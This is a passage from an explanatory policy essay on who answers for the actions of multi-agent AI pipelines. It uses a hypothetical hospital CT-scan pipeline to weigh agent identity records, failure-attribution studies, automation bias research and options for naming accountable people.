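Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities and attaches an answerable person to an agent. It is part of Entra, which many organisations use to manage staff accounts. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owner, who looks after it technically, from its sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. If the sponsor leaves, the organisation can have the sponsorship pass to the sponsor's manager.

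This is useful when an agent misbehaves and the security team needs someone to call. But the sponsor is not a legal duty-holder, because the role comes from Microsoft's software and the organisation's own policies. The role also attaches to the agent, not to each thing the agent does. The drafting agent's sponsor might be an IT manager who has no authority to refer patients and has never seen a CT request. Five agents could easily have five sponsors, none of whom is answerable for what goes missing between agents. A manager who inherits a sponsorship may not know what the agent is for.

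Payment software records consent better. In September 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol, a common way for agents to buy things using mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a shopper has agreed to. A shopper who is present signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. A shopper who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent can then buy anything that meets them. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

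A cart mandate is like a radiologist's approval of one patient's scan, and an intent mandate is like a consultant's written guidelines for authorising scans. In both fields, the value of advance consent depends on how well its conditions are written. A shopper who signs an intent mandate for "running shoes under £80" has consented to the purchase even if the agent buys a child's pair. The mandate would be strong evidence in a dispute, but payment rules and consumer law would determine who bore the loss.

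| Record | Who authorised the action? | Who answers for it? | Which program acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role setting in a framework | Not recorded | Not recorded | Only the label that the developer chose |
| Nested "act" claims | The person whose access the agents used, but not whether that person approved the action | Not recorded | Recorded, if the server includes the actors |
| IETF drafts on actor chains | As for "act" claims | Not recorded | Recorded, with better evidence of earlier steps |
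| Entra sponsor | Not recorded | A person, for the agent's purpose and continued use | The sponsor is linked to an identified agent |
| Payment mandate | The shopper, for one purchase or within set limits | Not recorded | Records that an agent took part |

A hospital could combine several of these records, but none of the five identifies a referrer, practitioner or operator, so the hospital would still have to add those legal roles.

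### Finding the step at fault

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could find the mistake by reading a failed pipeline's full log. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer difficult research questions. An algorithm had assembled most of the systems. The exception was Magentic-One, which people had designed by hand and whose logs were much longer.

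Three experts marked the agent and the step at fault in each log. They looked for the decisive error, which the study defines as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers, and they settled these cases by discussion.

GPT-4o searched the logs for the error in three ways: reading everything at once, going one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the step where the error occurred, but its 14.2% barely beat the 12% or so expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods fell to nearly zero for the step.

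Results have since improved a great deal, at least on short logs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps drew on the results of earlier ones and then trace the error back through the map. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar map but lets the model consult the original log as it goes. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and works backwards through the handoffs.

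| Study | Failures tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | All 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues, 2026 | Systems assembled by an algorithm | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, 2026 | Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | 1,140 other failures, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

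The overall score of 52.7% is inflated because about two-thirds of the 184 logs come from the automatically assembled systems and have ten steps or fewer. Magentic-One, the designed system, is closer to what a hospital might buy. When Luo and colleagues reran earlier methods with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best one found the right step in 36% of the Magentic-One failures.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on failures that people had labelled. It located 90.9% of the errors that researchers had planted in logs, but only 27.1% of the errors in a set of natural failures. A hospital could therefore place far too much confidence in an audit tool that a vendor demonstrates on planted errors.

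An audit tool can be useful even if it is wrong about some failures. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the whole set of Magentic-One logs. A hospital could use that result to decide which agent to replace, but it would be unfair to use it to decide who had harmed a particular patient. After a serious accident, it would be better to have people read the log, whether that takes half an hour or half a week.

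### What the log leaves out, and what counts as fault

Some of the errors are hard to find because the 184 logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with fuller records, including each agent's instructions, the messages it received, its use of tools and the design of the system. With the full record, their method found the right step 30% of the time and the right agent 66% of the time. When they removed the inputs and the system information, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. Step accuracy rose only to 33% when they reran the system from a suspect step to see whether a correction helped.

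Better records therefore help locate errors, but most remain unlocated. Part of the reason may be that the question of which step was at fault often has no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 logs. The experts disagreed about which step was at fault in up to about 60% of cases. They had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it writing code first.

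The studies also define fault differently, which would matter a great deal to the people around a pipeline. In the CT example, the drafting agent left out the letter about the earlier scan, the checking agent passed the request, and the radiographer scanned the patient:

- Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. That is the drafting agent's omission.
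- Chen and colleagues move the fault to a later checker if catching the mistake was explicitly that checker's job. The checking agent saw only the request, so the fault stays with the drafting agent. If the hospital had told a radiologist to look for earlier scans, it would move to the radiologist.
- Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the action after which success was no longer possible. That is the scan itself, which the radiographer carried out.

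Chen and colleagues' definition is closest to the law's, because it depends on who was supposed to do what. But investigators can apply it only after somebody has assigned the checks, so they cannot determine from the log alone who was responsible.

Naagarajan and Streif also show that failures often have no decisive action. They replayed 596 failures by agents that handled simulated airline and retail customers, and could confirm a point of no return in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human with the work undone. By convention, the researchers labelled the step where the agent gave up as the faulty one. A rule that always blamed the last step, without reading the log, was then right between 67% and 96% of the time. A high score on such data may reflect the labels more than skill at diagnosis, although several published methods kept a clear advantage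 on other data.

A list of legal roles is most useful for omissions like these. An agent leaves thousands of things undone, and its log does not show which of them mattered. The rule that a referrer must supply relevant earlier results identifies the omission that mattered and the person who should have supplied the results.

### What an affected person can use

Most of these records are for the organisation that runs the agents. The patient, who never asked an agent to do anything, still has to find out that software made a decision and get somebody to review it.

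For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) read 63 public research papers, technical guides and similar sources on AI agents, and noted which safeguards each one described clearly.

| Safeguard | Sources that described it clearly, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Control over the tools an agent can use | 40 |
| Monitoring or a record of the agent's actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before an action with serious consequences | 6 |
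| A checker that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one of the 63 sources clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about the design of AI in general, not a working agent. Yet 30 clearly acknowledged that agents can affect third parties. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an agent that changes an airline booking for several travellers. The customer who gave the instruction can refer back to the conversation, but the other travellers may know only that they have lost their seats.

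These figures don't show how many real systems lack a complaints procedure, because the study covered documents, not the systems themselves. One person did the coding, and the sources were mostly research papers, whose authors had little reason to discuss complaints. An NHS trust would have a complaints procedure whatever its software vendor had published. Connecting a complaint to the right action is harder than having a procedure. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each significant action an identifier that the affected person can quote, along with the name of the organisation that will review it.

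A letter with a reference number and the name of someone who can reconsider the decision would be most valuable to a patient whose scan the checking agent wrongly refused. A refused scan produces no images or radiation dose to prompt an inquiry, so the letter might be the only way the mistake comes to light.

### A log at every handoff

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of each handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. She has in mind chains where one firm's agent calls a second firm's agent, which calls a third's. Without such a record, an injured person could hardly prove which of them caused the harm, and a court would have no basis for dividing the damages. She also proposes a verifiable identity for every agent, and rules on how developers should share liability.

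Chen and colleagues' results show that it is useful to record what an agent received as well as what it wrote. Luo and colleagues found that handoffs help identify which steps to examine. When they stopped using handoffs and repeated content to choose steps, accuracy on the 184 failures fell from 46.7% to 42.4%. Much of the technology for keeping such records already exists. Srinivasan notes that OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls.

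But a log of handoffs would not show what the agents left out of them. In the CT example, it would contain the drafting agent's instructions and its finished request, both of which look fine. To discover the omission, an investigator would also need to know which documents the agent opened and which it could have opened. The log should therefore cover each agent's use of tools and data, as Chen and colleagues' records do.

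A fuller log would copy patients' details at every step, possibly onto the servers of several companies. Shi and DiFranzo warn that extensive logging can increase surveillance without giving anyone a better way to correct a mistake. A fuller log would also be long. The logs averaging 156 steps run to roughly 50,000 tokens each, about the length of a short novel, and the automated tools that might read them still miss the faulty step in about three out of four cases. A sensible rule would require detailed records for actions that are hard to reverse and much less detail for the rest, and would limit who can read the records and for how long.

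Srinivasan's log would identify the developer of each agent, which is useful in a lawsuit between companies. Its most important omission, which is easy to fix, is that it would not identify the hospital that used the agent or any person with a duty at that step. A radiographer about to start a scan needs to know which practitioner justified it, not who built the checking agent, and has no time to read a log. The log would have to include the practitioner's name before the scan begins.

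## Whether the named person can carry out the duty

A practitioner's name on the radiographer's screen shows that somebody accepted the duty to justify the scan. It doesn't show that the practitioner was able to perform it. For that, the practitioner must:

1. know which step is theirs and see enough of it to judge it
2. have the authority to stop the step or change it
3. have time to do so before the pipeline moves on
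4. be competent to recognise a mistake
5. be able to refuse without suffering for it

If any of these is missing, naming a person mostly gives the trust someone to blame. The list overlaps with what the EU AI Act requires of overseers. *Responsibility Before Automation*, an essay on that requirement, turns it into practical questions about what the overseer can see, what they can change and what happens when they say no.

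### Seeing the step and being able to change it

Suppose the trust names a ward doctor as the referrer for requests that the drafting agent prepares. If the agent has left out the letter about the earlier scan, reading the request carefully will not reveal the omission. The doctor would need to search the record, or at least see a list of the documents the agent had not opened.

The timing of the doctor's review also matters. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring the work as it happens, and steering the agent. An audit might well find the letter, but only after the patient had received the radiation. Monitoring suits visible failures, such as an agent deleting files, but an unopened letter is easy to miss.

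Telling people where software tends to fail is an easy partial remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with advice from a biased AI. Warnings reduced the bias that participants picked up from it. A doctor who knew that the drafting agent often skips scanned letters would at least know to check those letters.

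The named person may also lack the authority to carry out the duty. The radiographer can decline to run the scanner, but can't reopen a request that the checking agent has refused or make the drafting agent search the record again. The consultant who wrote the guidelines can change them, but can't stop the model developer from changing the model. In the experiment with teams of coding agents, making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more than telling all the agents they were responsible.

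Someone can also have full authority over a final decision but little influence on how it was reached. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes recruiters and credit officers who approve decisions after an AI system has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. Similarly, if an agent sorted the day's scans by urgency, a radiologist could overrule it on any scan but might not reach the last one until the evening.

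### Forty hours of checking a day

Suppose the hospital sends 400 patients a day through the pipeline, and the agents take 12 consequential steps for each patient, such as choosing which documents to read or setting the dose. That makes 4,800 steps a day. At 30 seconds per step, checking them all would take 40 hours, which is five people working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

Thirty seconds is enough for some checks. Radiologists in a recent experiment took 25 seconds to read a mammogram without AI prompts and 34 seconds with four or more prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But reading a chest CT, which has hundreds of images, takes far longer, as does reading a patient's record. If a doctor needed five minutes to look for each patient's earlier scans, those searches alone would take more than 33 hours a day.

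The trust could save time by checking less:

| What people check | Checks a day | Hours at 30 seconds a check | What they would not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 4,800 | 40 | Mistakes that take longer than 30 seconds to find |
| Three chosen steps for every patient | 1,200 | 10 | Mistakes at the other nine steps, unless the effects show up later |
| A random 10% of steps | 480 | 4 | About nine in ten mistakes |
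| All 12 steps for 40 random patients | 480 | 4 | Anything that happens to the other 360 patients |

Sampling is good at detecting common faults. If one step in 200 contained a serious mistake, the pipeline would make 24 a day, and a 10% sample would include two or three of them. If a new version of the model made them ten times as often, the sample would include about 24, and the checkers would probably notice that day.

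Sampling is slower to catch rare faults. Suppose the drafting agent makes a mistake on one patient a day, always someone whose earlier scan appears only in a scanned letter. Each day, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including that mistake. On average, the fault would affect ten patients by the time a checker looked at one of them, and the checker might still miss it.

Following 40 patients from the record to the report takes as long as checking 480 scattered steps, but it is probably a better way to check a pipeline. The checker might notice that the letter disappeared at the first handoff, which they would probably miss if they looked only at a single step and saw a request that fits the guidelines or sensible scanner settings.

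If the trust checks only certain steps, it should include the ones that nobody can undo. Refusals are also worth checking, because a patient the checking agent turns down never reaches the later checks. If the agent refused 20 patients a day, a practitioner could spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours.

The radiation regulations, though, require a person to authorise each scan and, on the better reading of the rules, to interpret each set of images, so the trust can use sampling on those steps only as an extra check.

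*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) warns that autonomous systems act faster than people can intercept them. For a CT scan, that speed is largely a choice. The patient has to travel to the scanner anyway, so the orchestrator could wait an hour for a radiographer's authorisation with little loss to anyone. An agent that moves money or deletes files may not have such a pause.

Hurrying the checker may also make them more susceptible to wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people assessed pathology images with AI advice, some of it wrong. Time pressure brought their answers closer to the wrong advice. It didn't make them give in to wrong advice more often, though there were too few such cases to be confident about that.

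### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

Trained people can miss an obvious problem in an image because software has marked the image as clear. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The effect was large in the newest experiment on radiologists.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study that compared reading with and without AI on 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed the cancer, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six, AuntMinnie reports. The readers also spent less time on those images.

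If the hospital's checkers did no better than that and the pipeline made 24 serious mistakes a day, they would miss about 15 of them even with 40 hours of checking.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

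*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reported a similar result. Readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. They still performed much better overall with the AI than without it, because it was right in 88% of cases.

The mammography experiments contained far more wrong suggestions than a hospital would accept from a real product. When the AI is usually right, people who follow it do little harm overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with AI, and accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations.

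That 0.6% is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. The fall to 39% in the mammography results concerns only cancers that the AI missed, so the two findings don't conflict. A trust deciding whether to buy a tool should care most about the overall effect, but a radiologist whose duty is to catch the tool's mistakes should care more about how well people do when it is wrong.

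People don't always defer to software more than to a colleague. Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

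A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. But the figures don't show how many of the suggestions they accepted were wrong, so a 98% approval rate could come from a careful reader with a good tool or from someone who approves most suggestions without checking them.

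A trust could test its checker by adding some requests with deliberate mistakes, blocking them from reaching the scanner, and counting how many the checker catches.

### A way to refuse

Sometimes people recognise an AI's mistake and follow it anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors classified breast images and then chose what to do for the patient. They changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly but the AI's risk estimate was wrong. More training in reading images would probably not have helped, because they had already read the image correctly.

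One possible reason reviewers leave AI errors uncorrected is the effort of correcting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

Fear of legal blame may also lead people to defer to AI. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), researchers Bernstein and Baird suggest that radiologists may defer because the patient's file records any disagreement with the AI. A lawyer would use the one time a radiologist was wrong to disagree, however often they had been right.

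The radiographer in the CT pipeline has two reasons to accept a request rather than query it. Accepting takes one click, while querying means finding a practitioner by phone as the patient waits and the queue grows. And if the scan turns out to have been necessary, the delay is attributed to the radiographer. The trust could make querying as quick as accepting, send each query to a practitioner on duty, and treat a mistaken query like any other honest mistake. Without such changes, the radiographer may have the authority to refuse a request but seldom be able to use it in practice.

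### Workers who explain an AI system's decisions

Some workers have no practical way to refuse. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had worked with an AI system for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs in which a system scheduled their work or made recommendations they were expected to follow. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, took place at the person's workplace, and included a demonstration of the system.

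The doctors still made the final decision. Their complaints were mostly requests for better advice. One radiologist wanted a warning when something about the scan, such as the thickness of the image slices, might make the software less reliable.

In the banks, software approved or refused loans and the staff had to explain the result. One banker said that refused customers ask the banker why, not the system. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only tell the customer, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. Their experience suggested that the software had missed important context, but they had little opportunity to add it or change the result.

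Workers in the third group could reject the system's choice but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

Lee and colleagues call the bank staff "explainers-of-record". They describe the general problem as an asymmetry between accountability and authority, in which workers still answer for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved to the software.

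Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this problem is. Because all the explainers worked in finance, the study can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of working in a bank. Its definition of AI includes software that follows fixed rules, so the problem can occur without agents. A multi-agent pipeline would probably make it worse, because the named person might not know which agent made the decision, whereas the bankers knew which system had refused the loan.

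SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić studied banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. Staff who had to explain decisions often felt pushed to go along with the AI, they found, if the job gave them no continuing chance to learn from those who received the explanations.

A ward doctor telling a patient that the checking agent had refused a scan would be in much the same position as the bankers. The doctor would need the reason for the refusal, some idea of what would change it, and a practitioner who can reconsider it.

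### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an accident in an automated system, who takes the blame despite having had limited control. The crumple zone of a car protects the people inside it, whereas this person protects the reputation of the technology. The safety driver in Tempe is a clear example, even though that driver was also at fault.

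MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* starts from the same crash and argues that leaders should build shared accounts of what happened instead of assigning blame. That may be good advice for a company trying to learn from an accident, but it's less useful to a regulator, who has to decide whether a particular person or company broke a duty.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about hospitals in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They think clinicians could draw legal liability away from everyone else involved with an AI system, the way a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford and lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

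In the usual arrangement, the software recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts or replaces it. If the patient comes to harm, the clinician is the easiest person to sue. To sue the software company, the patient must identify and prove a defect, which is expensive, and British product liability law predates modern software. Proving that the clinician was negligent takes less evidence. The employer then pays through vicarious liability, but only because a court has found the clinician at fault.

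Besides the legal risk, Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in patient safety incidents sometimes suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake can help, but that's hard when nobody knows why the software made it. Lawton and colleagues expect some clinicians simply to switch the software off.

The article explains why patients would sue clinicians, but it doesn't include figures on how often they have done so over AI. It also predates the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a hospital could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool, whether or not a clinician was at fault. The argument is stronger for disciplinary proceedings and for criminal charges under the radiation regulations, where an employer can't take the clinician's place.

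They would prefer to change what the software produces. For example, it could show the likely results of each treatment for the clinician and patient to discuss, instead of recommending insulin. In the CT pipeline, the checking agent could list the patient's earlier scans and show which criteria the request meets, instead of returning a pass. The radiographer would then have something to judge. Judging it would take longer than clicking on a pass, so the trust would have to pay for the time.

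### Why name someone at all

Despite these dangers, there are good reasons to name one person. A consultant who must answer for every scan authorised under their guidelines has a reason to ask awkward questions before signing them, such as which documents the drafting agent reads, who will tell them when the model changes, and whether they can switch the checking agent off. Members of a committee might each leave those questions to somebody else, as the firms at Grenfell did.

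Accountability may also make people check more carefully. Dratsch, quoted in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, says that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that the bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. But the radiologists in these experiments could examine the images themselves. Feeling accountable wouldn't help a ward doctor find a letter that the system doesn't display.

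Regulators also need someone to question. An inspector can ask a named consultant why the guidelines allowed a second scan within two weeks and find out whether the consultant can explain it. A question to "the trust" may go through several departments before it reaches anyone who knows the answer.

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group published the views of an international panel of AI experts. SmarterArticles reports that the panel considered the statement, "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 experts who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

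Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who was in the majority, warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to hide their own responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that treating agents as autonomous doesn't necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating them that way might be fine where the stakes are low.

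Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe recommend naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that uses it, so that responsibility "has somewhere real to land but remains shared". SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, and courts and newspapers will look for the name first.

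The recommendations are compatible if each person answers only for what they control. The consultant could answer for the guidelines, the vendor for testing the agents together, and the trust for giving people enough time to check. "Every decision" is harder to take literally, because the hospital's agents make 4,800 decisions a day and the person named for each one would usually never have considered it. The consultant can sensibly be accountable for a class of decisions, as already happens with written guidelines.

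The panel's votes are also weak evidence that naming people works, because someone can reject the idea of an autonomous decision maker and still doubt that a named employee would prevent many mistakes. Goldenfein (2026) argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that the usual reasons for human oversight, including locating responsibility within an automated workflow, are hard to substantiate.

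The consultant's awkward questions are more likely to lead to better controls if they ask them before accepting the role, because the trust can't lawfully scan anyone without a practitioner. Once the consultant has accepted, the trust has less reason to pay for the controls unless the consultant can withdraw. The consultant has even less influence if a colleague is willing to sign without asking.

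## Ways of assigning people to a pipeline, compared

The consultant who signs the guidelines answers for only one part of the CT pipeline. The trust still has to decide who, if anyone, answers for everything else the agents do. It has five main options:

1. Name a person for every step.
2. Name one person for the whole pipeline.
3. Name people only at boundaries, meaning points where an action is irreversible, needs a legal judgement or crosses into another organisation.
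4. Put the duties on organisations and name nobody.
5. Let the software hold the role.

British radiation law reserves several steps for people, so a trust could use either of the last two designs for those steps only if Parliament changed the regulations.

### A person for every step

The trust could write a name beside each step. With invented people to match the invented hospital, the list might look like this:

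| Step | Named person | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Dr Patel, ward doctor | The request contains the relevant medical data |
| Guideline check | Dr Okafor, consultant radiologist, and Tom Ellis, radiographer | The guidelines are sound (Okafor) and the request fits them (Ellis) |
| Settings and scan | Tom Ellis | The dose is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Interpretation | Dr Novak, reporting radiologist | The report is right and covers what the findings imply |
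| Follow-up | Sara Lind, clinic nurse | The letter and appointment match the report |

Tomašev and colleagues argue that clear roles and accountability limit the diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody can trace a failure to any one participant. They would also let an orchestrator assign a task only if someone can verify the result, and have it divide tasks until the parts are small enough to verify. Dividing the request would help Dr Patel check whether it gives the patient's kidney function, but would do much less to reveal what the agent had left out.

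The trust also has to write the list before it knows what the orchestrator will do. Suppose a patient's record contains a hospital letter in Polish. The orchestrator creates one sub-agent to translate the letter and another to summarise the translation, and the translator mistranslates "CT scan" as "X-ray". Neither sub-agent existed when the trust wrote its list, so neither has a name beside it. Burgess observes in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the design of such a system in effect changes with each request, and that there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human.

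The trust could make the orchestrator wait until someone accepts responsibility for each new sub-agent. But whoever was free would be taking responsibility for software they had never seen, and checking it would add to the 40 hours a day that checking the known steps already requires. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that anyone can reasonably expect a user to audit a sub-agent several handoffs away.

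### One person for the whole pipeline

The trust could instead make Dr Okafor the pipeline's lead, answerable for all five agents and any others that the orchestrator creates. Like a senior manager in finance, Dr Okafor would remain the named person however many agents there were.

Burgess provides some support for this design. In Burgess's theory, nobody can make a promise on another's behalf, so whoever receives an output is responsible for deciding to act on it. Under that principle alone, responsibility in the CT pipeline would pass from each agent to the next until it reached the radiographer who accepted the finished request. But Burgess also gives an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility" for it. The owner here would be the trust or the vendor, and the lead would be the person who represents that organisation.

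Singapore's government has published guidance that a lead could work from. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it on 22 January as advice to organisations on deploying agents responsibly. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps:

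- assess the risks and limit the agents' powers
- ensure human accountability at critical points
- apply technical controls throughout the agents' lifecycle
- help end users act responsibly, through transparency and training

A trust that followed this advice would need someone, such as a lead, to make the four steps fit together. However, accountability "at critical points" suggests that a lead isn't enough. According to Computer Weekly, the agency that developed the framework also warned that more capable and autonomous agents make human accountability harder, partly because of automation bias.

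Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and ask how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to vary with the task and give no figure. If five agents each perform one task per patient, and there are 400 patients a day, Dr Okafor would answer for 2,000 agent tasks a day, not counting those of any sub-agents.

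Dr Okafor could still, for example, decide which kinds of sub-agent the orchestrator may create, test new versions and switch the pipeline off. These duties concern the system, and someone else would have to consider the individual patient. The radiation regulations allow one person to be referrer, practitioner and operator, but Dr Okafor would then have to interpret 400 CT scans a day.

### People only at the boundaries

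A boundary design would leave most of the work to the agents and name people at only three kinds of point. It would name Tom Ellis for the scan because radiation exposure is irreversible. It would name Dr Patel, Dr Okafor, Tom Ellis and Dr Novak for the referral, justification, authorisation and interpretation, which the law reserves for people. If the vendor's agents sent records to another company, the trust would also name someone to approve that transfer, perhaps its information governance manager. Sara Lind would no longer be named, since anyone can correct a wrong appointment if they notice in time.

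The orchestrator could then create ten sub-agents to search a record without changing who is responsible for what, as long as none of them crossed a boundary.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to handle such points, which they call a liability firebreak. They start from an ordinary chain of contracts, in which a customer who suffers a loss claims against its supplier, and the supplier claims against its own supplier. Each party answers for the whole of the task it accepted and can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. In a long chain, though, the person who set the original goal may be very far from whoever carried it out. At a firebreak, which the parties agree in advance, an agent must do one of two things:

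1. assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the failure of any sub-agent
2. stop, and ask the human to renew its authority

Software can't owe anyone money, so under the first option the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. Suppose the vendor's interpretation agent requests a second opinion on a lung nodule from a specialist company's agent. The vendor could agree beforehand to pay for any harm the specialist company's agent causes, including harm from agents it calls. Otherwise the pipeline would pause for Dr Novak to decide whether to send the images.

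Under the first option, where the vendor accepts liability, the patient has a solvent company to sue, but perhaps nobody has considered whether the second opinion was wise. Under the second, a person considers that before anything happens. A vendor would probably choose the first whenever insurance cost less than waiting, so the trust should not let the vendor choose in every case. Accepting liability may be enough for a handoff to another company, but insurance would not make it lawful to scan a patient without a practitioner's justification.

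Tomašev and colleagues warn that stopping too often can cause alarm fatigue, in which overseers who receive constant requests start to approve them by habit. They propose letting routine work through and requiring a written justification or manual intervention when the system is uncertain or encounters something unexpected. That rule would not have stopped the settings agent in the CT example.

Mistakes can also happen between boundaries. The drafting agent overlooks the letter early on, and by the time the scan request reaches Tom Ellis for approval, it looks complete. A wrongly refused scan may not meet a boundary at all, because the trust can reverse a refusal, the regulations don't reserve it for a person, and it stays inside the hospital. The trust would have to add refusals to its list of boundaries.

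### Duties on organisations

The fourth design assigns duties to organisations without naming individuals. The trust might be accountable for using the pipeline and setting its goal, the vendor for testing the agents together, and the model developer for announcing new versions. Each organisation would decide which staff did the work and could change them without telling anyone.

The law would need a way to choose the organisation. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), in *Harvard Magazine*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. The categories come from medieval English law, which treated dogs, dangerous animals with owners, foxes and wolves differently.

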